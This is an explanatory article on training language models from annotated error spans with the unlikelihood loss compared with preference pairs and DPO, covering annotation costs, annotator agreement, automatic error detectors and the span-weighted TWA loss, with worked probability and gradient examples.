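# Learning from marked errors or from preference pairs: unlikelihood training on error spans compared with DPO

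## Background: marked errors, preference pairs and how a model learns from them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing likely words one after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then correct it with feedback on what it writes. In one kind of feedback, an annotator highlights the words that are wrong, and training lowers their probability, for instance with the *unlikelihood loss*, a penalty that falls to zero as the probability of the bad text does. In another, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one. The two responses form a *preference pair*, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loss for such pairs that is now known by the paper's title, or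 DPO for short.

Preference pairs are the usual choice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that they have become so common that people often treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name of the wider field, as a synonym for learning from them. Error marks are used in grading machine translation. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark *error spans* (stretches of wrong text) and give each a category and a severity. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, still listed MQM among the kinds of feedback that researchers had not fully used to improve models. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, then trained translation models directly on the marks and compared the result with DPO. Marks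 are still less studied than preference pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version November 2026) lists token-level feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail.

### How a model assigns probability to text

A model works in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a *prefix*, meaning the prompt and every token so far, the model produces a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores, called *logits*, can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that they are all positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the",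 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token (the most likely one, or a random draw weighted by probability), adds it to the prefix and repeats the process.

Since the probabilities have to add up to one, changing one of them changes at least one other. Suppose training lowers the logit of "all" in the toy case from 1.2 to 0.2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probability of "all" drops from 0.44 to 0.23, and "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.46 and becomes the most likely word. This happens whether or not "the" is a good continuation, so any method that works by making words less likely can also make a bad continuation more likely.

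The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Most training code uses logarithms, which turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. A response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35. If one token's probability falls to 0.01, the probability of the response falls to about 0.004. So a method can make a response much less likely by lowering the probability of a single token, and the total alone is not enough to identify that token.

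For ordinary text, training measures how wrong the model is with the *cross-entropy loss*, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the toy case, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". It would be zero if the model had given the right word a probability of 1. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over many tokens. At every position, the model receives the real preceding text, regardless of what it would have written itself, which Jurafsky and Martin call *teacher forcing*. If a training response contains an error, the error therefore becomes part of the prefix for every token after it.

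*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on a smaller set of example responses. It uses the same loss as the first stage of training, as Lambert explains, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. SFT treats every token in an example response as correct and trains the model only to make those tokens more likely. If a response contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake along with the rest.

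### One bad translation, five forms of feedback

Zhang and colleagues explain their method with an example in which a system translates a sentence as "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise" when the right translation was "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity". The wrong version is fluent, and "blessing in disguise" is a stock phrase, so a model trained on English text will tend to give it a high probability. Someone who notices the mistake could record it in at least five ways.

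| Form of feedback | What goes on record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Marked span | "a story about" and "disguise" are wrong, perhaps with a type and a severity for each | What the right words were; which tokens inside each span carry the fault |
| Preference pair | The right translation is better than the wrong one | Where the difference lies, how large it is, and whether the better one is any good |
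| Thumbs-down | The translation is bad | Where, why, and what would have been better |
| Correction | "an example of" replaces "a story about"; "adversity" replaces "disguise" | How serious each fault was; whether other wordings would have done as well |
| Discarded example | Nothing; the sentence never reaches training | Everything, including which parts were right |

The marked span, which looks like the most exact of these, is less exact than it seems. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "disguise" into the tokens "dis" and "guise". Zhang and colleagues point out that "guise" is then perhaps the most reasonable continuation of "a blessing in dis". The fault is in "dis". Likewise, the mark on "a story about" need not mean that "a" or "about" was a poor choice given the words before it. A span narrows the blame to a phrase, but that blame still has to be divided among the tokens.

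Unmarked text is also ambiguous. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked and disliked in a model's long answers. They were not asked to mark every flaw, so they may have approved of an unmarked passage or just let it pass. Professionals who mark translation errors aim to mark all of them, so a missing mark is better evidence that the text is fine.

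The two sentences in the table's preference pair differ only where one of them is wrong, which makes the pair unusually helpful. Real pairs usually differ in other places too. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person chooses between them. The second response might be "Tell me of an example of a blessing in hard times", which gets the meaning about right and also opens differently. The label then covers every difference between the two, including "Tell me of" against "Give me", which nobody meant to judge. CH-Wang and colleagues add that one response is rarely better than the other in all respects, so the preferred response may contain faults that the rejected one doesn't. Working out which tokens were responsible for a judgment of the whole response is the problem of *credit assignment*, and with preference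 pairs the training method has to do nearly all of it.

A thumbs-down gives even less detail about what went wrong. *Bridging the Gap* illustrates how much a single value, in this case a score, can hide. A Portuguese sentence says that the best food in the world is Portuguese, and a system translates it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The feedback might be a score of 0.7, which doesn't show that the translation reversed the meaning. Error marks would show a major accuracy error on "worst" and a minor fluency error on "are".

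Corrections provide the most information. Comparing the old text with the new gives a rough location for each fault, the new text can serve as an example for SFT, and the two versions together make a preference pair. Corrections also take more work, because the annotator has to write as well as judge. Detailed feedback is generally easy to convert into less detailed forms, but the reverse is difficult. For example, Zhang and colleagues create preference pairs for DPO by adding up the severity points of the marks in each translation and pairing translations with different totals, but the marks can't be recovered from those pairs.

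### Three choices that travel together

Phrases like "span-level unlikelihood" and "preference training" each cover several decisions that a developer could make separately.

One decision is how much text each piece of feedback should cover. Metz and colleagues treat this as a spectrum. For generated text, it runs from single words or tokens, through sentences and reasoning steps, to a complete piece of work. The marks on "a story about" and "disguise" are near the single-word end. The thumbs-down and the label on a pair both apply to the whole sentence.

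Metz and colleagues treat whether feedback is absolute or comparative as a separate dimension. Absolute feedback attaches a value to one target, as in "this phrase is wrong". Comparative feedback states a relation between two or more targets, as in "this translation is better than that one". Either kind can be coarse or fine. A thumbs-down is absolute and coarse, while a judgement that "adversity" is better than "disguise" after "a blessing in" would be comparative and very fine. A comparison doesn't indicate whether either option is good, so the better of two bad translations still enters the training data as the chosen response.

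The loss is the formula that turns the feedback into a change in the model's weights. Its name is often a poor guide to the form of the feedback. The unlikelihood loss does not require marked spans, and Zhang and colleagues also run a version that applies it to an entire translation whenever the translation contains any error. A pairwise loss can be used even when no annotator has compared responses. CH-Wang and colleagues take the spans that an annotator disliked, have the model rewrite them one at a time from left to right, and pair each version with the one before it, which turns span-level feedback into training pairs for a DPO-type loss. A token-level loss can likewise be trained on feedback about whole responses. *TokenRatio* (2026) proposes a preference model that works token by token but learns it only from comparisons of whole responses. It also observes that earlier "token-level"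 relatives of DPO still fit a model of preferences between whole responses, and differ mainly in how they spread that signal over the tokens.

Comparing unlikelihood training on error spans with DPO therefore changes three things at once: how precisely the feedback locates errors, whether it marks something as wrong or only ranks one translation above another, and the loss function. If span training does better, any of the three could be the reason. Only an experiment that varies one and holds the other two fixed can separate their effects. Unlikelihood training on whole translations comes close to doing this for location, since it uses the same annotated translations and the same basic penalty but drops the information about where the errors are. DPO on pairs made by adding up the error marks is a looser comparison, though it starts from the same annotations.

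### Whose text it is, and what to leave out

Feedback also differs in who wrote the text being judged. *On-policy* data consists of responses that the model in training wrote, and *off-policy* data consists of responses from other models or from people. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means data from the model exactly as it currently stands, while people who work on preference training also apply the term to text from the checkpoint they started with. The DPO procedure begins with on-policy pairs in this looser sense, although Rafailov and colleagues expect that in practice developers will want to reuse public datasets. The marked translations in Zhang and colleagues are off-policy because they come from systems that other teams entered in an annual translation contest. The distinction matters because a model can learn little from a mark on "disguise" if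 it already gives the word a probability of one in ten thousand at that point. Off-policy data may contain good wording that the model would not have found by itself, though.

Finally, a developer who knows where the errors are can drop or ignore them instead of penalising them. *Filtering* removes every example that contains an error before training starts. It is simple, but it also throws away correct words such as "Give me" and "a blessing in". *Masking* keeps the example but leaves the marked tokens out of the loss, as SFT does with the prompt, so training neither rewards nor penalises them. The masked words stay in the prefix. When the model trains on "a blessing in", the text before it still reads "Give me a story about", which a corrected model should no longer write. Zhang and colleagues call tokens that follow an error *off-trajectory*, and the developer has to decide separately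 whether to train on them.

Plain SFT raises the probability of the word "disguise", filtering and masking don't train on it, and a penalty lowers its probability. Someone with a stock of model outputs and a limited budget for feedback needs to answer several questions to choose among these methods. Is annotators' time better used for marking errors or comparing outputs? How does each loss change the probability of the wrong words and the words around them? What problems arise when training lowers probabilities, and how can they be limited? Which method produces the better model from the same annotated data, and do results from small or older models still hold for current ones? When is a penalty worth the trouble compared with leaving the bad text out?

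## Collecting the feedback: what annotators do and what it costs

Annotators who mark errors and those who choose between responses both spend much of their time reading. The cost of their feedback depends on how closely they have to read, how much they record about each error, and how hard it is to find people who can do the work.

### What annotators read and record

Under MQM, a professional translator reads the source text next to its translation, with the surrounding document for context, and marks the errors. Each error gets a category from a hierarchy (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on, with subtypes). Zhang and colleagues list the fixed weights: 25 points for a non-translation (text that doesn't render the source at all), 5 for any other major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The score is the sum of the points, so a higher score is worse. The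 sentence about Portuguese food, with its major error on "worst" and its minor one on "are", gets 6.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that the sum of marked errors can mislead, because it grows with the length of the text and counts some mistakes twice. In one of their examples, a system picks the wrong German verb for "enter", which makes the auxiliary verb wrong too, and the annotator marks both. Length hardly matters when developers compare translations of the same sentence, as Zhang and colleagues did to make preference pairs, but double counting can still decide which translation wins.

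MQM annotation needs specialists. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) recommends expert translators, training in the tool and the error hierarchy, sessions of about half an hour, and three annotators for each text. It estimates the total cost for all three annotators at roughly one US dollar per segment (a sentence or short paragraph), but cautions that this varies a lot.

Kocmi and colleagues designed a lighter protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), which drops MQM's error categories. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. They use a special tag for missing text, since there is nothing to highlight. Translators and bilingual speakers can do this without MQM training.

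For an A/B choice, the annotator reads the prompt, any source document and two responses, and records which is better. CH-Wang and colleagues told their annotators to record ties only in exceptional cases. Annotators need no training in linguistics, but they must know enough to judge the content. They also read about twice as much text as someone who marks a single response.

Correcting a text requires annotators to write as well as read. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, most of them translation students, work on German translations of English TED talks. Each person marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for 100 more. Correcting took about five times as long as marking, or 42 seconds more per sentence, which implies that marking took roughly ten seconds per sentence. The annotators also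 changed things that weren't wrong. They left 26% of the sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting. Comparing a translation with its correction is therefore a poor way to identify errors, because some of the changes are unnecessary rewording.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes the least effort, because the person who asked the question has usually read the response anyway. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) describes a loss called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization that lets developers train on such votes without pairing them, since it needs only separate examples of good and bad responses. However, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the users of a released product don't always give clean feedback. The nearest thing to a price comparison comes from translation, where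 Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM marking can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as a single overall score.

### Times and wages for marking

Kocmi and colleagues timed MQM and ESA on the same English–German translations. The typical annotator took 49 seconds per segment with MQM and 34 with ESA. With all annotators pooled, the medians were 38 and 29 seconds. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators, so each MQM segment cost nearly three times as much as an ESA segment.

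Most of the extra money pays for error categories, which training may not need. The loss that Zhang and colleagues apply to marked spans uses severity, and considers category only to give minor punctuation errors a lower weight. However, the MQM specialists were more thorough than the ESA annotators. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words as an attention check, the specialists marked 76% of these planted errors and the ESA annotators marked 56%.

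The newest timings come from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations, most of them by 2025 systems. Showing three translations of the same text side by side, instead of one at a time, cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and brought the annotators' scores closer together. The saving is smaller for training data made of marked errors, because the translators marked fewer errors per segment in the side-by-side view (1.5 against 1.9), so the time per marked error fell only from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. But the scores also rank the three translations, which gives a developer preference pairs from the same work.

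### Marking and comparing in one sitting

CH-Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback together. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, answered each question twice. Annotators read the question and both answers and skimmed the source document. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each from a prepared list, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. The average answer received 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked ones.

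An A/B choice yields one training pair for 419 seconds of work. In the full protocol, each of Llama's rewrites of a disliked span adds another pair. The protocol can yield 10.4 pairs (4.7 from each answer, plus the A/B choice), or one for every 44 seconds.

CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. They didn't train on the A/B choices from the full protocol, and excluding those leaves 9.4 pairs at 48 seconds each. More importantly, the pairs from one answer are nearly identical, because neighbouring versions differ by a single edit. Five such pairs probably teach a model much less than five pairs from five different questions. If each answer counts only once, as the original against its final rewrite, the protocol gives two pairs in 455 seconds, or one every 228 seconds. That is a little under twice as fast as A/B choices, compared with more than nine times as fast by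 the simple count.

The training results also suggest that the kind of pairs matters more than the number. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on different sets of pairs and had four people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. They summarised the 263 comparisons as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the top model | Elo from an automated judge |
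|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |
| Stepwise edits, random subset | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on the full rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |

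Stepwise edits lead A/B choices by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time, but with so few prompts the interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The human judgments don't reliably separate stepwise edits from full rewrites, or even from first edits. Dropping almost four fifths of the stepwise pairs lowered the score by only 14 points, which is well within the noise. The automated judge, which compared answers to 138 prompts, put the lead over A/B choices at 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291, so stepwise edits probably do have some advantage over A/B choices.

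It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the human marks. The experiment didn't have Llama rewrite its answers without seeing any marks, so some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself. The models trained on edits also had a round of SFT on the rewrites first, which the A/B model didn't, although SFT made no difference on its own. CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO and three related losses and kept the best one for each type of data. They found that marks can lead to better preference pairs than A/B choices do. They didn't test unlikelihood training, so their results don't show whether lowering the probability of the disliked words directly would have worked as well or better.

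### Does finding the error come free?

Zhang and colleagues argue that marks may take little more work than labels, since a person who labels a response "has hallucination" must already have found the hallucination. The timings from CH-Wang and colleagues seem to support this. Their full protocol added 36 seconds for about ten highlighted spans, with almost four reasons ticked for each. That is under four seconds per span, hardly long enough to drag a cursor and tick the boxes, so annotators who highlighted as they read probably also reached their final choice faster.

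Zhang and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues, who paid crowd workers to judge long answers to factual questions. Either kind of feedback took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Workers who marked errors highlighted the faults in one answer, pointed to source sentences containing information it had left out, and wrote a corrected version. Workers who gave preferences read four answers and made all six possible comparisons between them. Six minutes therefore produced either one marked and corrected answer or six preference pairs, at about a minute each. Either task could have been made quicker, by dropping the correction or by comparing only two answers. The equal times depend on how Wu and colleagues set up the tasks, so they don't establish that marking an answer takes no longer than comparing it with another.

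The argument also has a gap. An annotator can stop reading at the first error if the label is only "contains an error", but marking every error means reading to the end and checking even the passages that look fine. If a long response has an obvious mistake in its first line, most of the work of marking its errors could come after that first one is found.

People can also notice that a text is worse without marking the reason. The ESA annotators marked only 56% of the planted errors, but they scored the damaged translation lower than the intact one in 86% of cases. Annotators can base an overall score on an impression, or on a fault they saw but didn't highlight.

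Some faults have no specific location in a response. Wu and colleagues' workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete, and they recorded this against the whole answer because there was no text to mark. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators couldn't mark omissions or wrong word order, and said they chose to rewrite sentences that had these problems. CH-Wang and colleagues' list of complaints includes that a passage is too one-sided and that the assistant misunderstood the question. An annotator can attach such a complaint to a sentence, but deleting or penalising that sentence won't necessarily fix the response. The same is true of a cold tone or a badly organised answer. A comparison between whole responses can take all these faults into account. The case for marking errors is strongest for local ones that a careful reader has to check one at a time, such as false claims and mistranslated words.

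### How far annotators agree

CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators work on the same 100 items. Agreement on the A/B choices was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement on exact spans was negligible. They treat the variation as information about what different people care about, because an annotator might well agree with a mark that someone else made.

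Some of the disagreement is only about where a span begins and ends. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time. For irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material, they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (pieces of a sentence between commas or semicolons). These raw percentages include agreement by chance. Still, a developer can probably make marks more consistent by widening them to the whole sentence, though they will then include more words that aren't part of the error.

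Professional translators, who try to mark every error, also disagree a great deal. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between pairs of experienced MQM annotators with character-level F1. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the first person's marked characters that the second also marked and the share of the second's that the first also marked. Identical marks would score 1, and these pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.35.

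To find out why, Riley and colleagues gave translators a finished set of marks to revise. If the first set was simply incomplete, the second pass should add marks and delete hardly any. Translators who revised their own work deleted about 10% of the marks and added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. When they revised a colleague's work, they deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%. So incompleteness is the larger problem, but translators also reject some of their colleagues' marks. Even when both sets of marks being compared had been through a second pass, the F1 between them was only 0.36 to 0.39.

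How many errors annotators miss depends heavily on their skill. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares highly skilled translators with the ordinary annotators of WMT, the annual translation contest. The skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators found, while the WMT annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators found. A mark is therefore much stronger evidence that a word is wrong than a missing mark is that a word is right, so the data support penalizing marked words more firmly than they support rewarding all unmarked ones.

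Annotators agree more on serious errors. In the English–Russian annotations in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), one expert's marks covered 47% of another's on average, but 65% of those the other considered severe. Weighting marks by severity, as MQM does, therefore also gives more weight to the more reliable ones. A second pass would improve the rest, but Riley and colleagues measured agreement and didn't train translation models on the revised marks, so it's unclear whether a developer should pay for a second pass or for marks on new text.

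### Automatic error marking

Until recently, models were poor substitutes for human annotators. Zhang and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2024, examples of human error marks on other translations of the same source, then asked it to mark new translations. Its character-level F1 against professional MQM marks was only 19.14 out of 100. It found 29% of the characters that the professionals had marked, and only 14% of the characters it flagged were ones they had marked. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) reports similarly low agreement for two specialised detectors, whose spans matched human ones in 24 to 42 of every 200 translations, depending on the language and the detector.

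By October 2026, the best detectors agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Popov and colleagues tested detectors on 600 English–Russian translations that several professional linguists had marked. A single call to GPT-5.4, with detailed instructions and good examples, reached a span-level F1 of 48.7, and a combination of three models reached 52.1. One expert scored 45.5 against the others. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gemini's 19.14 because Popov and colleagues matched whole spans. The detectors' higher scores mean that their marks were closer to a typical expert's than another expert's were, but not that they made fewer mistakes than an expert would. The detectors cost about a twentieth as much as the experts.

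The instructions and examples made a large difference. With an older, widely used MQM prompt, GPT-5.4 reached only 31.3. In a test with its predecessor GPT-5.2, adding examples marked by ordinary WMT annotators gave worse results than using no examples, while examples that several experts had agreed on helped. A developer who wants cheap automatic marks still needs some careful human ones, but perhaps for only about a hundred translations, since Popov and colleagues drew their examples from 96.

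Detectors may learn less well from human marks than from a model's own marks. Lyu and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, propose 256 sets of marks for each translation, kept the set that agreed best with the others, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. The resulting detector reached an F1 of up to 0.577 against human MQM marks, compared with 0.454 for the same model after SFT on human marks for the same translations. This is probably because the consensus labels are more consistent than those from many annotators who each miss different errors. The method takes a lot of computation to set up, as the experiments used 48 high-end graphics processors for about ten weeks.

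Smaller and older detectors still raise many false alarms. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) got an 8-billion-parameter model to find nearly 70% of the wrong words in Chinese–English translations, but its F1 of 33.78 implies that humans had marked only about 22% of the words it flagged as wrong. xCOMET, a specialised detector that researchers often use, did no better on 2025 contest translations. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that only 19.8% of its flags matched a human mark. A developer who penalised every word flagged by such a detector would mostly be penalising words that no annotator had marked.

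In 2021, marking errors cost about 33 cents per annotator per segment. At that price, having one professional mark 28,000 translations, the size of Zhang and colleagues' English–German training set, would cost around $9,000. At a twentieth of that price, it would cost less than $500. Cost is no longer a strong reason to avoid collecting marks, at least for translation.

Developers can also have people check automatic marks, although reports of the time this saves differ. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that filling in suggested errors beforehand cut the time per error span from 71 to 31 seconds. Riley and colleagues found that it improved the final marks but shortened the work by only 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. Part of the gap may come from measuring time per span, which falls when more spans are marked.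 Riley and colleagues also used early detectors that found far fewer errors than people did, so the translators still had to do most of the searching. Translators also missed some false marks. When Riley and colleagues planted them on text that no annotator had faulted, translators left 13% unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German.

These results come from translation, where a detector can check the output against the source text. CH-Wang and colleagues haven't yet tried replacing their annotators with a model for the longer, more open answers they studied. Cheap automatic marking also doesn't settle the choice between marking and comparing, because models can make A/B choices too, and developers increasingly use them this way. Popov and colleagues' results give some reason to keep people for A/B choices. Their best detector matched the experts at locating errors, but it picked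 the translation with the better overall MQM score in 69.3% of pairs, compared with 75.3% for the experts.

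## Training on marked errors with the unlikelihood loss

Training on a highlighted phrase requires a loss that falls as the model's probability for the phrase falls. The formula for that loss determines how much each training step lowers the probability of the wrong words and how much it changes the probabilities of everything else the model could have written there.

### From repetition to marked errors

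Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a model with ordinary training continued Wikipedia passages by always picking its most likely token, about 44% of the four-word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. To fix this, Welleck and colleagues added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss at every position:

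loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The unwanted tokens were all those that had already appeared in the passage, except the actual next token, so no annotator was needed.

In this version, every position has a correct token as well as unwanted ones. An annotator who marks "disguise" as wrong without correcting it supplies only the unwanted token. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, point out that developers can then reward good tokens only at other positions. They also found that these rewards were necessary, because with a penalty alone, their model produced only disfluent text after a few training steps.

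Welleck and colleagues' second version is closer to training on marked errors. The model continued a passage by 100 tokens, a program found the tokens in repeated phrases, and the loss penalised those tokens, without a replacement for the model to learn from. Half of the updates used this penalty and half used the ordinary loss. After 1,500 updates, the share of repeats fell from 44% to 14%.

Penalising random tokens also reduced repetition. On a separate set of passages, penalising the repeated phrases cut repeats from 43% to 13%, and penalising a random tenth of the generated tokens cut them to 25%. So more than half of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right tokens. This is probably because the text was generated by always choosing the token the model rated most likely, so lowering the probability of any of those tokens helps to break the loops. Repetition may be unusual in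 this way, but a developer who has paid for human marks could check by also training with randomly placed marks.

### What each loss does to the logits

Let p be the probability of the bad token and p_j the probability of some other token j at the same position. Under the softmax, increasing the bad token's logit raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and increasing token j's logit lowers p at the rate p × p_j. The gradient of a loss with respect to either logit is the rate at which p changes with that logit, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to p. This slope is 1/(1 − p) for the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), and 1/p for *negative likelihood*, log p, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed.

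| Loss | Gradient on the bad token's logit | Gradient on the logit of each other token j |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | p | −p_j × p/(1 − p) |
| Negative likelihood | 1 − p | −p_j |

An optimiser moves against the gradient, so both losses lower the bad token's logit and raise all the others. Every entry in the first row is the entry below it multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the bad token, so at a single position the two losses push the logits in exactly the same direction and differ only in strength. A single number describes that strength because the sum of the other tokens' entries is always equal in size to the bad token's entry.

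| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood loss | Strength of its push | Negative likelihood loss | Strength of its push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.9999 |

Unlikelihood pushes less and less as the model stops producing a token, while negative likelihood pushes hardest on tokens that the model would almost never write. When a token's probability is 0.9, unlikelihood pushes it down nine times as hard as negative likelihood does, but at 0.01 negative likelihood pushes 99 times as hard as unlikelihood. Negative likelihood also has no lower bound, so it can outweigh the terms that reward good text, as Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi note.

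Because of this fading, marks on another system's text are wasted wherever the model already gives the marked word a tiny probability. A developer can check for this before paying annotators by running the model over the text once, without training it, to get the probability of every token. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi found that training on a model's own text also made the changes more targeted than training on labelled text from elsewhere.

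Neither loss depends on which of the other tokens is right. In the four-word example with the prefix "So long and thanks for", suppose that "all" is wrong and "that" is right. The table shows how far one training step of size 1 would move each logit. The correction column uses Welleck and colleagues' combined loss with α = 1.

| Next word | Probability | Unlikelihood with a correction | Unlikelihood alone | Negative likelihood alone |
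|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (wrong) | 0.44 | −0.89 | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| the | 0.33 | −0.07 | +0.26 | +0.33 |
| your | 0.15 | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| that (right) | 0.08 | +0.98 | +0.06 | +0.08 |

A correction boosts only the right word, while a mark without one boosts "the" four times as much as "that" because the model already preferred "the". After this one step of unlikelihood alone, "all" dropped to 0.30, "the" rose to 0.44 and "that" barely moved, from 0.08 to 0.09. A mark without a correction therefore works best when the model's next choice is good. A developer can check this with little effort by looking at what the model ranks second at a sample of marked positions.

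### Training with Annotations, step by step

Zhang and colleagues published their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It takes translations with MQM marks and calculates the loss for each one as follows.

1. Split the translation into tokens and map each marked stretch of characters to the tokens that it covers.
2. Give each marked span its MQM points as a weight w (5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones), except that a non-translation gets 5 instead of 25.
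3. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each span to get the probability of the whole span, p_span, and add a penalty of −|w| × log(1 − p_span).
4. Add the ordinary cross-entropy loss for every token before the first error.
5. Add nothing for unmarked tokens after the first error.

A translation with no marks gets cross-entropy throughout, just as in SFT. The mistranslated sentence from the background section gets a mixture:

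| Text | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|
| Give me | Cross-entropy on each token |
| a story about | One penalty for the whole span |
| a blessing in | None |
| disguise | One penalty for the whole span |

Only two words of this sentence count as good examples, even though "a blessing in" is correct. The earlier the first error comes, the fewer correct tokens the model learns from. A 30-token translation with its first error at the sixth token contributes five tokens of positive training. Error-free translations and those with late errors are therefore important in a TWA dataset, because they supply most of the text that keeps the model fluent.

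### One penalty per token or one per span

TWA's third step is unusual. A simpler method would apply the unlikelihood loss to each token in the span separately, as Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi did in their experiments with the loss. The two methods differ when a word has more than one token.

Suppose again that the vocabulary splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". Suppose also, for illustration, that the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.40 after "a blessing in", and "guise" a probability of 0.95 after "a blessing in dis". With separate penalties, the push on each token's logit equals the token's probability. The loss therefore pushes "guise" down more than twice as hard as "dis", even though "guise" only completes the word.

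With one penalty for the span, p_span is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. A small increase in a token's logit raises p_span at the rate p_span × (1 − p_i), where p_i is that token's own probability, and the slope of the penalty is 1/(1 − p_span). The push on token i is therefore

p_span/(1 − p_span) × (1 − p_i)

For "dis" this is 0.61 × 0.6, or about 0.37, and for "guise" it is 0.61 × 0.05, or about 0.03. If the span has only one token, the formula reduces to p, as before.

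The gap widens as training goes on. Once the probability of "dis" has fallen to 0.1, the span penalty pushes "dis" with a strength of 0.09 and "guise" with a strength of 0.005. Separate penalties would still push "guise" with a strength of 0.95 for as long as its probability stayed at 0.95, even though the model now rarely writes the "dis" that comes before it. This could make the model worse at finishing "disguise" in sentences where that is the right word.

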